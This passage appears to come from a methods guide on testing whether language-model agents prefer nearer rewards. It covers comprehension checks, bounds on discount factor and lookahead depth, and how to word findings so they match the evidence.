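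The experimenter should report results for every agent and item alongside those for any selected group, and can also estimate how often the checks are wrong. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment on spotting false news. About 82% of participants passed each of three comprehension questions, but only 66% passed all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more people understood the material than passed every question.

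Their method uses three separate checks to estimate the effect of a treatment among participants who really understood it. It assumes that, among people with the same true understanding, a mistake on one check doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. Three questions in nearly the same words would probably violate this assumption for a language model, so the checks should differ in form.

### Reporting a range when a check fails

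Suppose again that when the 20 tokens are three steps away, the agent waits for them in 30% of open runs and 35% of stated-total runs, and that in open runs it usually waits when they are one or two steps away. The experimenter should list every combination of discount factor and lookahead depth that fits these choices, rather than a single discount factor.

| Lookahead depth | Discount factors that fit the open choices |
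|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 0.71 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 0.71 to 0.79 |

*Calculated from the agent's usual choice at each delay, with 20 tokens later against 10 now.*

An agent with a depth of 1 would have taken the 10 at two steps. At greater depths, waiting at two steps requires 20δ² to be more than 10, so δ must be above 0.71. If the agent can see the third room, taking the 10 there also requires 20δ³ to be less than 10, so δ must be below 0.79.

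Putting 100 tokens in the third room can narrow the list further. If the agent still takes the 10, either it doesn't see that room or its discount factor is below 0.46. A discount factor that low contradicts its willingness to wait two steps, so this result would rule out the bottom row. The experimenter could then report a lookahead depth of 2 and a discount factor anywhere from 0.71 to 1.

The list would be longer if other checks had failed. If the agent may doubt that it will receive the reward, the figures in the bottom row apply to its discount factor multiplied by the continuation probability it expects, so its discount factor alone could be as high as 1. If choices are noisier, the experimenter can keep every combination whose predicted waiting rates fall within the intervals around the observed rates. To do this with the model that Abels and colleagues fitted, the experimenter would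 need to add a term for each lookahead depth. If no combination fits, the experimenter should report that no discount factor describes the agent. This may be true of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* whose choices didn't follow the expected pattern.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Checks passed | Wording allowed |
|---|---|
| None, but a single discount factor fits the choices | "Acts as if it discounts later payoffs" |
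| Instruction reading and horizon belief | "Takes the smaller payoff even though it can state the rules and the number of steps left" |
| The above, plus stated objective | "Can collect the later payoff when told to maximize the total, but often takes the smaller one when left to choose" |
| The above, plus payoff size, with doubt about payment ruled out | "Prefers nearer payoffs in this task when the objective is left open" |
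| The above, plus a good fit at several delays | The same, "with a discount factor of 0.73 to 0.76 per step" |

The agent in the invented study qualifies for the fourth wording. To use the fifth, the experimenter still has to test the shorter delays.

Any of these statements should include the exact model version, settings, prompts and run dates, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Lin also advises treating results from fewer than about five models as describing only those models. An experimenter who tested three agents could report that all three preferred nearer payoffs in this task, but not that language-model agents generally do.
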